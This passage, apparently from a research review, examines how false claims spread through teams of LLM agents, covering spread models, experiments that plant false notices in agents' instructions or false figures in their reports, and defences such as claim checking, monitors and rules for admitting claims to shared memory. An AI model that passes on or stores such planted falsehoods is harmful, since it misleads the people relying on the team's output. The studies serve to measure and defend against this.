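where s is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix. In a network where influence can circulate, repeated multiplication by this matrix eventually makes the error grow or shrink by a constant factor, 1 − δ + βρ(A). Here ρ(A), the spectral radius, is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. The factor exceeds 1, and the error grows, when

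βρ(A) > δ.

The spectral radius is a kind of average number of readers that gives extra weight to well-connected agents. According to *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025), it is k if every agent has links to k others, and √m for a star with m workers. The spectral radius is therefore 3 for the four-agent mesh and about 1.73 for a four-agent star, which has three workers. With β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, both are far above the threshold.

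The same condition applies to diseases. In *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks* (2011), the critical ratio of infection rate to cure rate is 1/ρ(A). But *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) stresses that this threshold is exact only for models that use average probabilities, such as this one. In a real team of four, an error can die out by chance even above the threshold.

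### Why the threshold fails for a chain

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues built a chain of five agents in which each sends text only to the next. The chain's matrix A has a spectral radius of zero. Each multiplication by A moves an error one place along the chain, and after five multiplications no error remains, which is possible only if every eigenvalue is zero. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves the same for any one-way network without loops, so MetaGPT's extra forward links leave the spectral radius at zero.

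The growth condition for a chain is therefore 0 > δ, which can never hold. Yet the notice reached every agent in MetaGPT and most of the agents in LangChain.

The update rule still applies, since an agent can adopt a claim from the one before it whether or not there are loops. But the spectral radius describes the long run. *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) explains that a rumour on a network with few loops may reach most members and still disappear later. In the fitted chain, δ was 0.005, so an agent would take about 138 rounds to have an even chance of dropping the claim, and the experiment lasted only five rounds.

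For a chain, the chance that an error reaches the last agent is more informative. The fitted β was 0.92, so an error would cross all four links at the first opportunity with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%. Further rounds would raise this probability.

The researchers also tested a chain to which they added each of the four possible backward links with probability 30%. Even one backward link creates a loop and raises the spectral radius from 0 to 1, well above the threshold at the fitted values. But coverage after five rounds was 82%, compared with 92% in the one-way chain. The draw had a 24% chance of adding no backward links, but even then the spectral radius would be a poor guide to coverage. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

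### How well the rule describes real agents

The fitted curves followed the observed averages closely, but this was an easy test because the researchers adjusted two parameters to match four averages for each arrangement. They also used a random codeword instead of a false claim and counted an agent as affected if it repeated the codeword exactly, which an agent can do without believing anything.

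The best-fitting value of β was 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. Xie and colleagues treat β as a property of the agents and A as a property of the arrangement, but here β depended on the arrangement too. This may be because an agent that reads from four others pays less attention to each.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, found a steadier rate with six copies of the model grok-4.3, each linked to two, four or five others. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours respectively adopted an error directly from its source, which is one third of those that received it in each case. When the researchers let the errors run their full course on 12 tasks, the share of other agents misled was 20% with two links and 33% with four or five.

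The rule also assumes that each source makes a separate attempt to persuade the reader. With β = 0.4, one source persuades a reader 40% of the time, two 64% and three 78%, so each additional source adds less than the last. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured a different pattern in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. They told an agent how many of its ten peers accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The agent's chance of adopting the forecast followed an S-shaped curve, rising little with the first endorsements and then steeply around a threshold. For one plausible forecast, Qwen reached a 50% chance of adoption with three expert peers but needed more than nine unreliable ones.

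With a curve like this, an error spreads best where an agent's neighbours also talk to one another and can all endorse it. In simulated groups with such clusters, 67% of agents ended up believing the claim, compared with 43% in random networks with the same average number of links. The spectral radius can't explain this difference, because it is at least as high in the random networks.

False claims do not always spread fastest when every agent can talk to every other. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) compares several arrangements of agents that ended with similar levels of acceptance. For the Qwen models, the last agent to accept a claim did so after an average of 5.07 rounds when all agents were connected, but 3.73 rounds when they formed two communities.

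### An error at the hub and an error at the edge

In the two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, Xie and colleagues compared a notice in the coordinator's instructions with the same kind of notice in a worker's. The coordinator's notice reached 100% of the team, while the worker's reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. One agent in a team of four is 25%, so if these figures include the worker that received the notice, even that worker often failed to repeat it. LangGraph's supervisor may not have called on that worker.

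The update rule predicts a much smaller gap. With a coordinator, three workers and the fitted values for a star (β = 0.67 and δ = 0), coverage after three rounds would be 97% if the false notice starts with the coordinator and 88% if it starts with a worker. The rule uses the same β in both directions, but the real coordinators must have been much less likely to pass on a worker's claim than workers were to accept a coordinator's, unless many of the affected workers never got to speak.

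A coordinator can therefore contain its workers' errors, but workers do little to contain the coordinator's. This may explain why other researchers have found hierarchies robust. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Huang and colleagues introduced mistakes into agents' responses and found that a hierarchical team lost 5.5% of its performance, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. A hierarchy should look robust in such a test if most mistakes occur below the coordinator.

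### A notice in the instructions and a claim in a message

All these notices began in an agent's instructions, which agents normally treat as coming from the people in charge. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues sent a false claim as an ordinary message, with nothing added to make it persuasive, and it rarely reached the final product.

This experiment used four agents in each framework and three kinds of task: analysing a data file, solving maths problems while checking each step with a calculator, and looking up a fact in an encyclopedia. Each framework attempted 20 tasks of each kind, three times each. The reported percentages work out to 57 affected products in 1,080 runs, or about 5%. Almost half of those 57 came from MetaGPT's maths tasks, where 47% of runs were affected. No products were affected in ten of the 18 combinations of framework and task type.

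The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and in what they measured. An agent may repeat a false claim in a message, for example, without the claim reaching the final product. Still, the gap between 5% and nearly 100% is large enough that we shouldn't assume every agent mistake spreads as widely as the false notice did in the six frameworks.

A hallucination that one agent posts in a group chat is more like the ordinary message, while a stale project note that software loads into an agent's instructions is more like the notice. The Village agents' saved instruction to mention Heifer's "validation" is somewhere in between.

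### The cost of a late correction

Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to reverse as agents build on them. They intervened in a workflow at different steps and measured how many rounds of work had already relied on the error. The average was 1.0 when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Intervening later therefore leaves more work to check and perhaps redo.

However, this number will rise the longer the correction is delayed in any team that has not noticed its mistake. It measures how much there is to repair, so a team with a high number might still accept the correction immediately.

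Banerjee and Moghaddas tested resistance more directly by also measuring how often an agent that already held a claim would keep it. In a simulated group of 30 agents, they gradually added members that never changed their minds until everyone believed the claim. When they gradually removed that pressure, the whole group still believed it. Implausible claims needed the most pressure to take hold, but once everyone believed them, they lasted as well as plausible ones.

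These agents knew only how many of their peers agreed, and nobody gave them evidence against the claim. A correction that explains where an error came from could work better, as Binksmith's message about the contact list may have done.

### Self-reflection and claim checking

In their last set of experiments, Xie and colleagues compared two ways of catching errors before an agent sends a message. In self-reflection, the agent reviews its own message and revises it. In claim checking, separate software breaks the message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The software sends contradicted claims back for rewriting and, depending on the setting, either looks up uncertain claims in a knowledge base or forwards them with a warning.

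Self-reflection kept 32% of final products free of the false claim, and the three settings of claim checking kept 89%, 93% and 94%. But two thirds of these runs used deliberately persuasive claims, against which self-reflection kept only about 6% of products clean. The runs with a plain false claim are a better guide to honest mistakes:

| Framework | No defence | Self-reflection | Claim checking (strictest setting) |
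|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 21% | 18% | 0% |
| AutoGen | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| LangGraph | 7% | 27% | 8% |
| All three | 10% | 15% | 3% |

Each figure is the share of final products that the claim affected, averaged over the three kinds of task. Self-reflection helped slightly in MetaGPT and AutoGen but coincided with a much higher rate in LangGraph. Claim checking nearly eliminated the problem in MetaGPT but had no effect in LangGraph, so its benefit for plain errors is smaller and less consistent than the overall figures suggest.

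The claim checker also had a knowledge base, whereas an agent that rereads its message still has the false claim in its context and may have nothing to compare it with. The checker's advantage may therefore come more from access to independent evidence than from being separate from the agent.

Detecting errors did not help unless the defence could also block messages. When the researchers removed the blocking step, only 3% of products stayed clean, about the same as with no defence in that test. But blocking whole messages often kept teams from completing the task. A monitor called AGrail replaced suspicious messages with placeholders and kept 75% to 83% of products clean, depending on the kind of task, but teams both avoided the error and completed the task in only 5% to 21% of runs. With the strictest claim checking, they did so in 88% to 99%.

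Claim checking took 150 to 215 seconds per task, compared with 101 for self-reflection, and the strictest setting used more than four times as many tokens.

### When a correction responds to an old error

A slow check can also respond to something the agents no longer believe. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, studies what happens when agents adjust a numerical estimate on the basis of an old error. In its simplest form, the model is

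x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t − d)

where x is the error, k is the strength of the correction and d is the delay in rounds. Suppose a group's estimate has been 10 too high for several rounds, and a checker with a delay of two rounds begins to correct it with strength 0.8. The first correction reduces the error to 2. The next two still respond to the original error of 10, so they move it to −6 and then −14. The corrections eventually reverse, but by round 8 the estimate is more than 21 too high.

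The estimate settles only if k is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). That limit falls from 2 with no delay to 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five, so a slower checker has to make smaller corrections.

Itkin proves that the limit is exact for this linear model and derives a similar limit for networks whose agents also move towards their neighbours' estimates. The network proof requires any two agents to influence each other equally, so it does not cover a one-way chain. In a simulation where the checker's corrections level off for large errors, lasting swings began at 1.017 times the predicted limit, the first tested value above it.

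The evidence from language models is weaker. Itkin gave six models eight numerical questions. A program outside the models calculated each correction, and a prompt told the agents to follow it. The correction strength was 0.5, which is stable without a delay but unstable with a delay of five rounds. With the delay, five of the models overshot the right answer in 96% to 100% of runs, and the sixth did so in 58%. Without the delay, they overshot in at most 4%. The agents could carry out a delayed correction, but the experiment imposed the rule that made it unstable, so it doesn't show that agents follow such a rule when they ordinarily check facts.

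Itkin also tested 400 factual questions, with a checker that responded either immediately or five rounds late. Three agents discussed each question with four others that always gave wrong answers. The rate of wrong answers hardly changed. On one set of questions it was 11.8% without the delay and 11.1% with it, and on the other it was 7.8% either way. The agents declined to answer so often that the results do not show whether the delay made their accuracy more or less variable.

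Correcting a factual answer also can't overshoot into an opposite error, as correcting a numerical estimate can. But errors can return if something keeps producing them. In the linear model, a source that adds an error g every round leaves a stable group with a lasting error of g/k, however quickly the checker responds. An agent with a false notice in its instructions could be such a source. Correcting its messages would reduce the damage, but somebody would still have to remove the notice.

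## A false figure rewritten as it passes down a line of agents

The false notice that Xie and colleagues planted could spread in nearly its original words. In many teams, however, each agent makes something new from what it receives, such as a calculation from a figure or a report from a calculation. Two experiments on errors in this kind of work seem to conflict. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, found that false numbers become harder to detect as four agents rewrite them in turn. Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that answers contain less hallucination after passing through two or three models.

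### One false cost in four forms

Singh and Pawar built a line of agents that analyses company accounts. The first agent extracts figures, the second calculates with them, the third writes up the results, and the fourth edits and approves the report. The questions came from FinanceBench, a test based on the public filings of US companies. Its public release has 150 questions that cite 84 filings by 32 companies, according to *Bad Genius* (2026). Singh and Pawar used 140 reports and had a program insert two or three false numbers into each at the first stage, 346 in total. The program raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and moved percentages by 3 to 12 points.

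One of their examples puts Boeing's costs for 2022 at $71.2 billion. Boeing (2023) reported costs of $63.1 billion that year and revenue of $66.6 billion. The table shows what the error might become at each stage, based on these reported figures.

| Stage | What the text might contain | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Costs were $71.2 billion. | One line of the accounts |
| Calculation | The gross margin was −6.9%. | Revenue, costs and the formula |
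| Narrative | Boeing spent more on its products and services than it earned from them. | The same, plus the knowledge that this sentence rests on a margin |
| Approved conclusion | Poor cost control is the main risk for investors. | The reasons behind the judgement |

The true gross margin was 5.3%. The accounts print neither that figure nor the false −6.9%, so an agent that searches them for the margin will find nothing to compare. It may instead find Boeing's operating loss that year, after research and administration costs, which was also 5.3% of revenue and makes a negative gross margin look plausible. By the last stage, an analyst with the correct accounts might agree that Boeing has a problem with costs, even though the report bases that conclusion on a false figure.

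Calculation can also expose an error. If the second agent went on to subtract research and administration costs from the false margin, it would get an operating loss of about $11.6 billion, while the accounts show a loss of $3.5 billion. But it could notice the discrepancy only if it had those other lines of the accounts.

GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the inserted errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. Singh and Pawar also tested four other models on the first stage, where detection ranged from 51% for Llama 3 70B to 87% for Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught most of the false percentages, which were often absurd, but were worse at catching false dollar amounts. A model that doesn't have the filing has little reason to think that a company of Boeing's size spent $63 billion rather than $71 billion. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen's detection rate would fall to between 60% and 65% by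 the last stage.

Most of the errors, 244 of 346, remained detectable by at least one method at every stage. Another 23.7% went undetected in the final report. Singh and Pawar describe these as having survived, but some may have disappeared from the report, because a detector also finds nothing when an agent has left out the false figure.

### What an escape probability counts

Singh and Pawar model the line as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. An error starts as a raw fact and becomes a derived figure, then narrative, then "invisible". If sₖ is the probability that an error escapes at boundary k, its probability of surviving a line of n agents is

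P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁.

The reported escape probabilities for the three boundaries are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The last figure does not mean that 89.3% of the errors that reach the last boundary get past it.

The probabilities come from a run in which a simple program checked the text at each handoff, comparing the numbers with the correct values and allowing a difference of 2%. The escape probability is the share of errors that the program missed at that point, so the three checks detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7%. They detected largely the same errors. Together they detected 76.9%, so the second and third checks found only about five errors that the first had missed.

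Because of this overlap, the formula underestimates how many errors escape all three checks. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 10.6%, but the actual share was 23.1%. The formula requires the checks to be independent, and an error that escaped the first check usually escaped the others too.

Another problem with the 89.3% figure is that whenever a check found a false number, it added a note telling later agents to use the correct one. The third check may therefore have found few errors because the agents had already removed them. In a run without checks, the false figure was still in the text in 96.8% of cases at the first stage, 92.2% at the second, 65.9% at the third and 60.7% at the fourth. The largest drop came at the third stage, when calculations became narrative, as the model predicts. But about two thirds of the false figures were still visible in the text at that stage, so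 the change of form can't fully explain why the third check found only one in ten.

Comparing the final reports gives better evidence for checking early. False figures remained in 60.7% of cases with no checks, 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. Part of this difference may come from the method of correction, since no agent is left to act on a note added after the last one has finished. The program also had the correct values already, which a team would normally have to look up.

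Even with checks at every handoff, the correct value replaced the false one in only 54.0% of cases. In many others, the agents removed the false number without replacing it. This lowered the reports' average quality score from 4.44 to 3.93. However, the evaluator judged only whether each report was consistent with itself, so it could penalise a missing number without giving any credit for the removal of a false one.

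These results come from one arrangement of agents and one subject, and Singh and Pawar tested only errors of 5% or more. Smaller errors may be more common in practice, and a check with a 2% tolerance would probably miss them more often.

### Three models answering in turn

Jamshidi and colleagues measured mistakes that models made on their own, rather than errors planted by the researchers. They asked questions about ten topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and blockchain. Two models answered in turn in 250 runs, and three models did so in another 250. Each model after the first saw the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own.

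To score an answer, the researchers split it into claims. They compared each claim with reference material and had a language model judge whether it was correct, unsupported, invented, contradictory or inconsistent with its context. The hallucination score averages the results over all the claims and runs from 0 to 1. A separate score, factual accuracy, measures how well the claims agree with verified reference facts.

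| Length of line | Hallucination score, first answer | Hallucination score, last answer | Accuracy, first answer | Accuracy, last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 78.9% | 76.9% |

An answer can contain less hallucination and also be less accurate. Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Eight match reference facts and get a hallucination score of 0.3 each, while two are false and get 0.9, so the average score is 0.42 and the accuracy is 80%. The next agent makes the two false claims so vague that they score only 0.3, though they still match no reference fact. It also deletes one of the correct claims. The average score falls to 0.30, but only seven of the remaining nine claims match a reference fact, so accuracy falls to 78%.

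The agents in the experiment corrected some errors and passed others on. From one answer to the next, they corrected 35.2% of the claims that the researchers tracked, weakened 19.4% and deleted 11.4%. About a fifth of the claims were hallucinations that passed through unchanged, and 7.3% got worse. The agents also distorted or needlessly removed 3.8% that had been right.

Vagueness can be a sensible response to doubt. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) discusses the well-known false claim by Google's chatbot Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Bard could have avoided the mistake by writing only that the telescope had taken such pictures. But a claim without support may still be true, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that models' long answers contain many more unsupported claims than claims that the evidence contradicts.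 An agent that deletes every claim it can't support will therefore probably delete some true ones.

A score can also improve without the reader learning anything new. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model to avoid hallucination when writing biographies. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of correct claims more than doubled because the model stopped making most of the others. That is a real benefit, and the model lost very little. Jamshidi's agents lost more, but their drop of two percentage points in accuracy is still small.

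It is less clear how much of the change came from adding agents. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score equals the average for first answers, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for third answers. The models therefore seem to have worked in the same order throughout the main experiment, with DeepSeek-V3 second. If Llama simply writes more cautiously than GPT-5.3, the score would fall along the line without any agent correcting another.

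A further test with all six possible orders helps separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 wrote the last of three answers, its hallucination score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models. Its average was 0.418 when it wrote first, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped. Its accuracy was about 79% in both positions. With Llama last, the hallucination score was lower still, at 0.263 or 0.271, but accuracy was only about 77%. Much of the accuracy lost in the three-agent line may therefore be due to Llama writing the last answer rather than to the number of agents.

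Topic affected scores more than the length of the line did. Average scores ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes, a wider gap than the one between the first and last answers in a line of three agents. The 500 runs covered only ten topics, so they are a narrower test than a reader might assume.

### Whether the results conflict

The same rewriting can count as a danger in one experiment and an improvement in the other. Suppose an agent replaces "$71.2 billion" with "Boeing struggled to control its costs." Singh and Pawar would treat this as an error that has become harder to check, but a hallucination score would probably fall because the new sentence is vague and easy to support. Even without checks, Singh and Pawar's false figures were missing from 39% of final reports. Neither experiment shows how often the conclusions that depended on a false figure disappeared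 along with it.

The agents also differed in the information available to them. A model that reads a mistake about photosynthesis has probably learned the right answer in training, so it can correct the mistake without opening a document. But few models would have memorized Boeing's exact costs for a given year, and an agent that receives only another agent's calculation can't recover them from the text.

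Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested what happens when agents have neither a source nor useful prior knowledge. A brief with twelve invented facts went down a line of six agents, each of which had to pass on all of it. A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, preserved at least 97% of the facts to the end, while a very small Qwen model preserved between 61% and 82%, depending on the format of the message. Zeng then changed one person's name halfway down the line of small models. The wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of cases, about as often as the original name did when left unchanged. Nothing else in the brief implied the original name, so the later agents had no way to notice the change.

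Capable agents told to keep everything can therefore pass text along without distorting it, but the results change when they may choose what to keep. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through 100 steps, at each of which Gemini 3 Flash shared "the important parts". The article shrank to about 50 words and kept about nine of its 26 tracked details, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived and the sum of money usually did, but percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear within three steps. Readers found such shortened texts more credible than the originals.

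This matters for errors like the Boeing figure because a false sum of money could remain after the details that would help a reader question it are lost. Even a short line of agents can make a claim sound more certain. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output up to five times, most of the added certainty appeared in the first paraphrase.

The origin of the errors may also matter. Singh and Pawar inserted precise numbers, while Jamshidi's models made their own mistakes, many of them presumably vaguer. Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs with injected errors and lines of five and seven agents, but give no results for them. A direct test would be to insert the same kind of error into answers about photosynthesis and about a private document, then let some of the later agents open the source. If agents without the source corrected the photosynthesis answers but not the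 ones about the private document, prior knowledge would explain much of the difference between the two experiments.

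## False claims in a shared memory with every read and write logged

A shared memory store keeps each piece of text available to the whole team, whereas a line of agents passes it on only once. In September 2026, Li and colleagues published the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which tracks false claims through such a store. "Promotion" is their term for letting a claim into the shared memory. They invented the facts and wrote the source documents, so they knew which claims were false and which documents were copies of others. They also logged every write to the store and every read by an agent. With the Village's contact list, by contrast, people had to work out afterwards where the claim had come from.

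### Six agents, six rounds and a known lineage

One scenario concerns a fictional county board that has appointed a new head, Petra Kyle. In the second of six rounds, one agent receives a web text that names Kyle, while another receives a web text that names Maro Dain. In the fourth round, a third agent receives an official record confirming Kyle. The team has six agents, and every round works in the same way:

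1. An agent reads any documents assigned to it, along with the claims already in the shared memory.
2. It proposes new claims, one sentence each. For each claim it must list the documents behind it and any memory entry it relied on.
3. An admission rule decides whether the claim enters the memory. The rule has access to the claim, the cited documents and their types, and the existing entries. It has no information about which documents are copies, which claims are false or what the agents have read.

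At the end, a separate reader gets a question, such as who now heads the board. It must answer using only the shared memory, in at most ten words, or reply "unknown".

Li and colleagues ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The first three are small models with open weights. In each run, the agents and the reader used the same model.

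The researchers first used lineage to identify the agents' false statements, counting any statement that repeated a false document word for word, cited one, or relied on a false memory entry. This method counted 405 statements by Opus agents that asserted something false, but also 839 that didn't, many of them hedged remarks that cited a false document. It missed 1,524 false statements by Llama agents, which often repeated a claim without citing anything. Lineage shows where a claim came from, but not whether an agent has adopted it. For the final results, Claude Opus 5 judged what each sentence asserted. Two people separately labelled 120 of the sentences without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 87% and 88% of them.

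### A false belief with and without a true rival

When the memory held one false claim and nothing true to contradict it, the agent reading it gave the false answer in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. The agent always replied "unknown" when the memory held no claim.

The first result is less alarming than it looks because the reader's instructions described the memory as a store of "vetted beliefs" and allowed no other source. The county board was also fictional, so the model could not have learned about it in training. A reader that follows such instructions should repeat what it finds. Still, when a reader has no other source, the admission rule is the last chance to stop an error.

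A true claim in the same memory made a large difference. When the memory held one false claim and a competing true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and gave both answers in another 46. The false value appeared, alone or with the true one, in 60% of Qwen's answers, 43% of Gemma's, 33% of Llama's and 16% of Opus's.

However, the true claim had an advantage, because all the tests with a rival claim came from scenarios like the county board one, in which a later document confirms the truth. The reader may have found two entries for Kyle and one for Dain, or an entry that began "Local records confirm". We don't know how often the reader would choose a single true entry over a false one that seemed equally well supported.

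A true claim seemed to protect the reader less as false entries accumulated beside it. With three or more false entries, the reader gave only the false answer in ten of 24 tests (42%), compared with none of eight when there were two, but these samples are small. Llama agents repeated false claims far more than the others did, so they probably produced most of the memories with many false entries, and some of the increase may be due to the model rather than the number of false entries.

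Still, other experiments make the effect plausible. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about fictional people, places and products. The models favoured a table from a government agency over one from a social media user, but switched to the user's table when it appeared twice, even though both copies named the same user. Repeating the table shifted their preference by an average of 30 percentage points. Naming two users above a single table shifted it by only six, so the models were responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

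Repetition still influences models when the text is reworded. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked four models controversial yes-or-no questions and then showed them passages that opposed their first answer. Several rewordings of one passage changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for different passages. A language model wrote the rewordings, while the other passages came from the web, so clearer writing may explain part of the gap. Repetition had less influence, but still some, when the models started with a passage from each side.

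### Rules for what enters the memory

Li and colleagues tested several rules for admitting claims to the shared memory. The most permissive admits everything. Another, which they call majority vote, admits a claim if a cited document supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. This rule provides little cross-checking, because a false document always supports its own claim. A third rule has a language model judge each proposed claim.

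A stricter rule merges documents with nearly the same wording, so that a copy doesn't count twice, and then requires at least two independent sources. The last rule relies on the declared type of each source. It admits a claim that has recent support from an authoritative source, such as an official register, if nothing contradicts it.

| Admission rule | False answers | Correct answers, where the scenario included the truth |
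|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two independent sources | 11–18% | 17% |
| Trusted source type | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the four models.

The vote did almost nothing to protect the reader, even when it refused most false proposals. With Llama agents, it refused 89% of them, yet the reader gave a false answer in 45% of scenarios, compared with 47% when every proposal was accepted. Most of the refused proposals repeated a false claim without citing a document. The claim had usually already entered the memory through an earlier proposal that did cite one, and a single entry was enough to mislead the reader. The share of false proposals that a rule refuses is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects the reader.

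The judge's performance depended on the model. Qwen admitted all 78 proposals in the 60 basic scenarios, which had no deliberately paired documents. Llama cut false answers from 47% to 22% and raised correct ones from 68% to 78%, perhaps because it kept many repeated errors out of the memory. Opus cut false answers from 44% to 19%, but correct ones also fell, from 73% to 40%. A judge that reads only the documents behind a claim has little to test the claim against. A-MemGuard, an existing program that checks new entries for consistency, had the same difficulty and refused at most 18% of false proposals. More material may not be enough. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a study of deliberate manipulation, agents accepted rumours more than half the time even when a judge had the original material.

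Requiring two independent sources kept out many errors, but also most true claims. In the 60 basic scenarios, the rule admitted neither the true claim nor the false one. The county board example suggests why. The two documents that name Kyle reach different agents two rounds apart, so neither agent's proposal is likely to cite both. A rule that instead held the first proposal and added the later support to it might have admitted the claim naming Kyle.

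Database research offers a more sophisticated way to detect copying. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for combining sources that may have copied from one another. The method estimates each source's accuracy and its dependence on others from the pattern of agreement between them. Shared mistakes are a useful clue because two sources are unlikely to make the same unusual error separately. However, Li and colleagues' version used the same comparison of wording as the simpler rule, and it made exactly the same decisions as that rule with the three open models.

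Trusting the source type gave the best balance, but that result depends on the mix of scenarios. This rule admitted false claims only in the ten scenarios per model where a false claim carried an authoritative label. A team that relied on outdated official records would encounter such claims more often.

None of these rules makes full use of the evidence. Li and colleagues also tested them on 400 fixed cases drawn from published collections of annotated claims and citations. The correct decision in each case was either to admit the claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. The best hand-written rule was right 37% of the time. Two simple statistical models, trained on other cases with the same kinds of information, were right about 65% of the time.

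### One false claim in three forms

To find out what each rule was responding to, the researchers gave one agent two documents that made the same false claim. The second document was a word-for-word copy of the first, a reworded copy, or a reworded copy labeled as an official record. They ran ten scenarios of each kind with every model. The table shows how often the agent then gave the false answer.

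| Admission rule | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Two independent sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Trusted source type | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Two sources, copies detected by meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Two sources, true lineage known | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule that requires two sources detects copies by their wording, so it may count a reworded copy as a second source. For example, if one document says the board appointed Maro Dain as its head and another says Maro Dain now leads the board, the rule may count them as separate reports. Rewording doesn't affect trust based on source type, but that method fails when a source is labelled as the wrong type.

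The last two rows are diagnostic tests that Li and colleagues ran only with Qwen and Opus. In one, a program merged two documents if each implied the other, which caught most of the reworded copies. This method could also merge independent reports of the same fact, since those imply each other too, but it rarely did so here and admitted 95% of true claims with independent support. In the other test, the rule used the actual lineage, which a real team would not normally have, and stopped every copy.

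When Opus judged its own team's proposals, it refused all ten false claims that came with a word-for-word copy and nine of the ten that came with a reworded one. It refused exactly as many true claims, so it had apparently learned to distrust copies rather than to recognise false claims.

### Independent sources that are both wrong

The rule with perfect knowledge of lineage had the same problem. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with true claims, this rule refused all 40 whose second document was a copy, whether reworded or not. When the two documents were independent, it admitted 95% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones.

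Whether a claim was copied doesn't determine whether it is true. A copy of a correct phone number is still correct, and two clerks who have never met can make the same mistake. By tracing where two entries came from, a reader can tell whether to count them as one piece of evidence or two, but not how reliable that evidence is.

Agreement between independent sources is usually much better evidence than it was in this test, where the benchmark gave independent support to equal numbers of true and false claims, so agreement carried no information about which were true. Suppose two independent sources each name the wrong person 10% of the time, picking the wrong name at random from ten possibilities. Both are right 81% of the time and give the same wrong name only 0.1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 99.9% of the time. Even if every mistake led to the same wrong name, they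 would be right 98.8% of the time when they agreed. The 95% figure therefore shows a limit of copy detection, not how often independent sources share an error.

Records from real agents give a rough idea of how often a note with independent support is still unsafe to store. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) had people assess notes that agents might save for future use. In one group of 83 candidates, 46 had independent support, but the assessors considered seven of those unsafe to store. They could reject even a correct note if it would mislead an agent working on something else.

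A shared memory can accept copied claims without treating each copy as new evidence. *Beyond Memory Majority* proposes a system that stores related entries and, when somebody asks a question, works out how many independent sources they represent. It weighs each source by its clearest entry, so ten copies of a claim add no more weight than one. A true claim from a single good source still counts once, even if others have copied it. If the entries don't contain enough independent evidence, the system can search the memory again or trace an entry back to the one it came from. This approach depends on good estimates of how reliable the sources are.

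### What agents added when they reread the memory

Li and colleagues also tested how much write-back contributed to the errors. They ran the 60 basic scenarios twice with Qwen and Opus, admitting every proposal. In the second run the agents could no longer read the shared memory, but the final reader still could.

| Model | Agents' access to memory | Proposals per scenario | False entries in total | False answers |
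|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 8.3 | 28 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 2.2 | 27 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 1.3 | 33 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 1.7 | 33 | 25% |

When Opus agents could not read the shared memory, they made about three quarters fewer proposals but only one fewer false entry. The number of scenarios with false answers differed by two for Opus and three for Qwen, which is too small a difference to show that rereading misled the agents. Nearly all the errors came from the source documents, and the agents passed them on whether or not they could read each other's entries.

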